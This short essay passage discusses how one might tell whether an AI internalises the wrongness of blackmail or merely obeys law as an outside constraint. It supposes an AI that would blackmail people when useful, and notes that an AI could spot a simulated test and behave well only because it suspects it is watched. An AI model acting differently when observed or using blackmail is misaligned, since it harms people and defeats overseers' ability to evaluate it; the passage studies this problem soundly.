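A change in the law could show which attitude an AI has. If a legislature accidentally repealed the law against blackmail, an AI that treated the law only as an outside constraint would start using blackmail whenever it was useful. An AI that had learned from the law why blackmail is wrong would still refuse. Developers could simulate such a repeal, but the AI might recognise the simulation and have reason to think that someone was watching. An AI that only feared punishment would then behave the same way as one that understood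 why blackmail is wrong.
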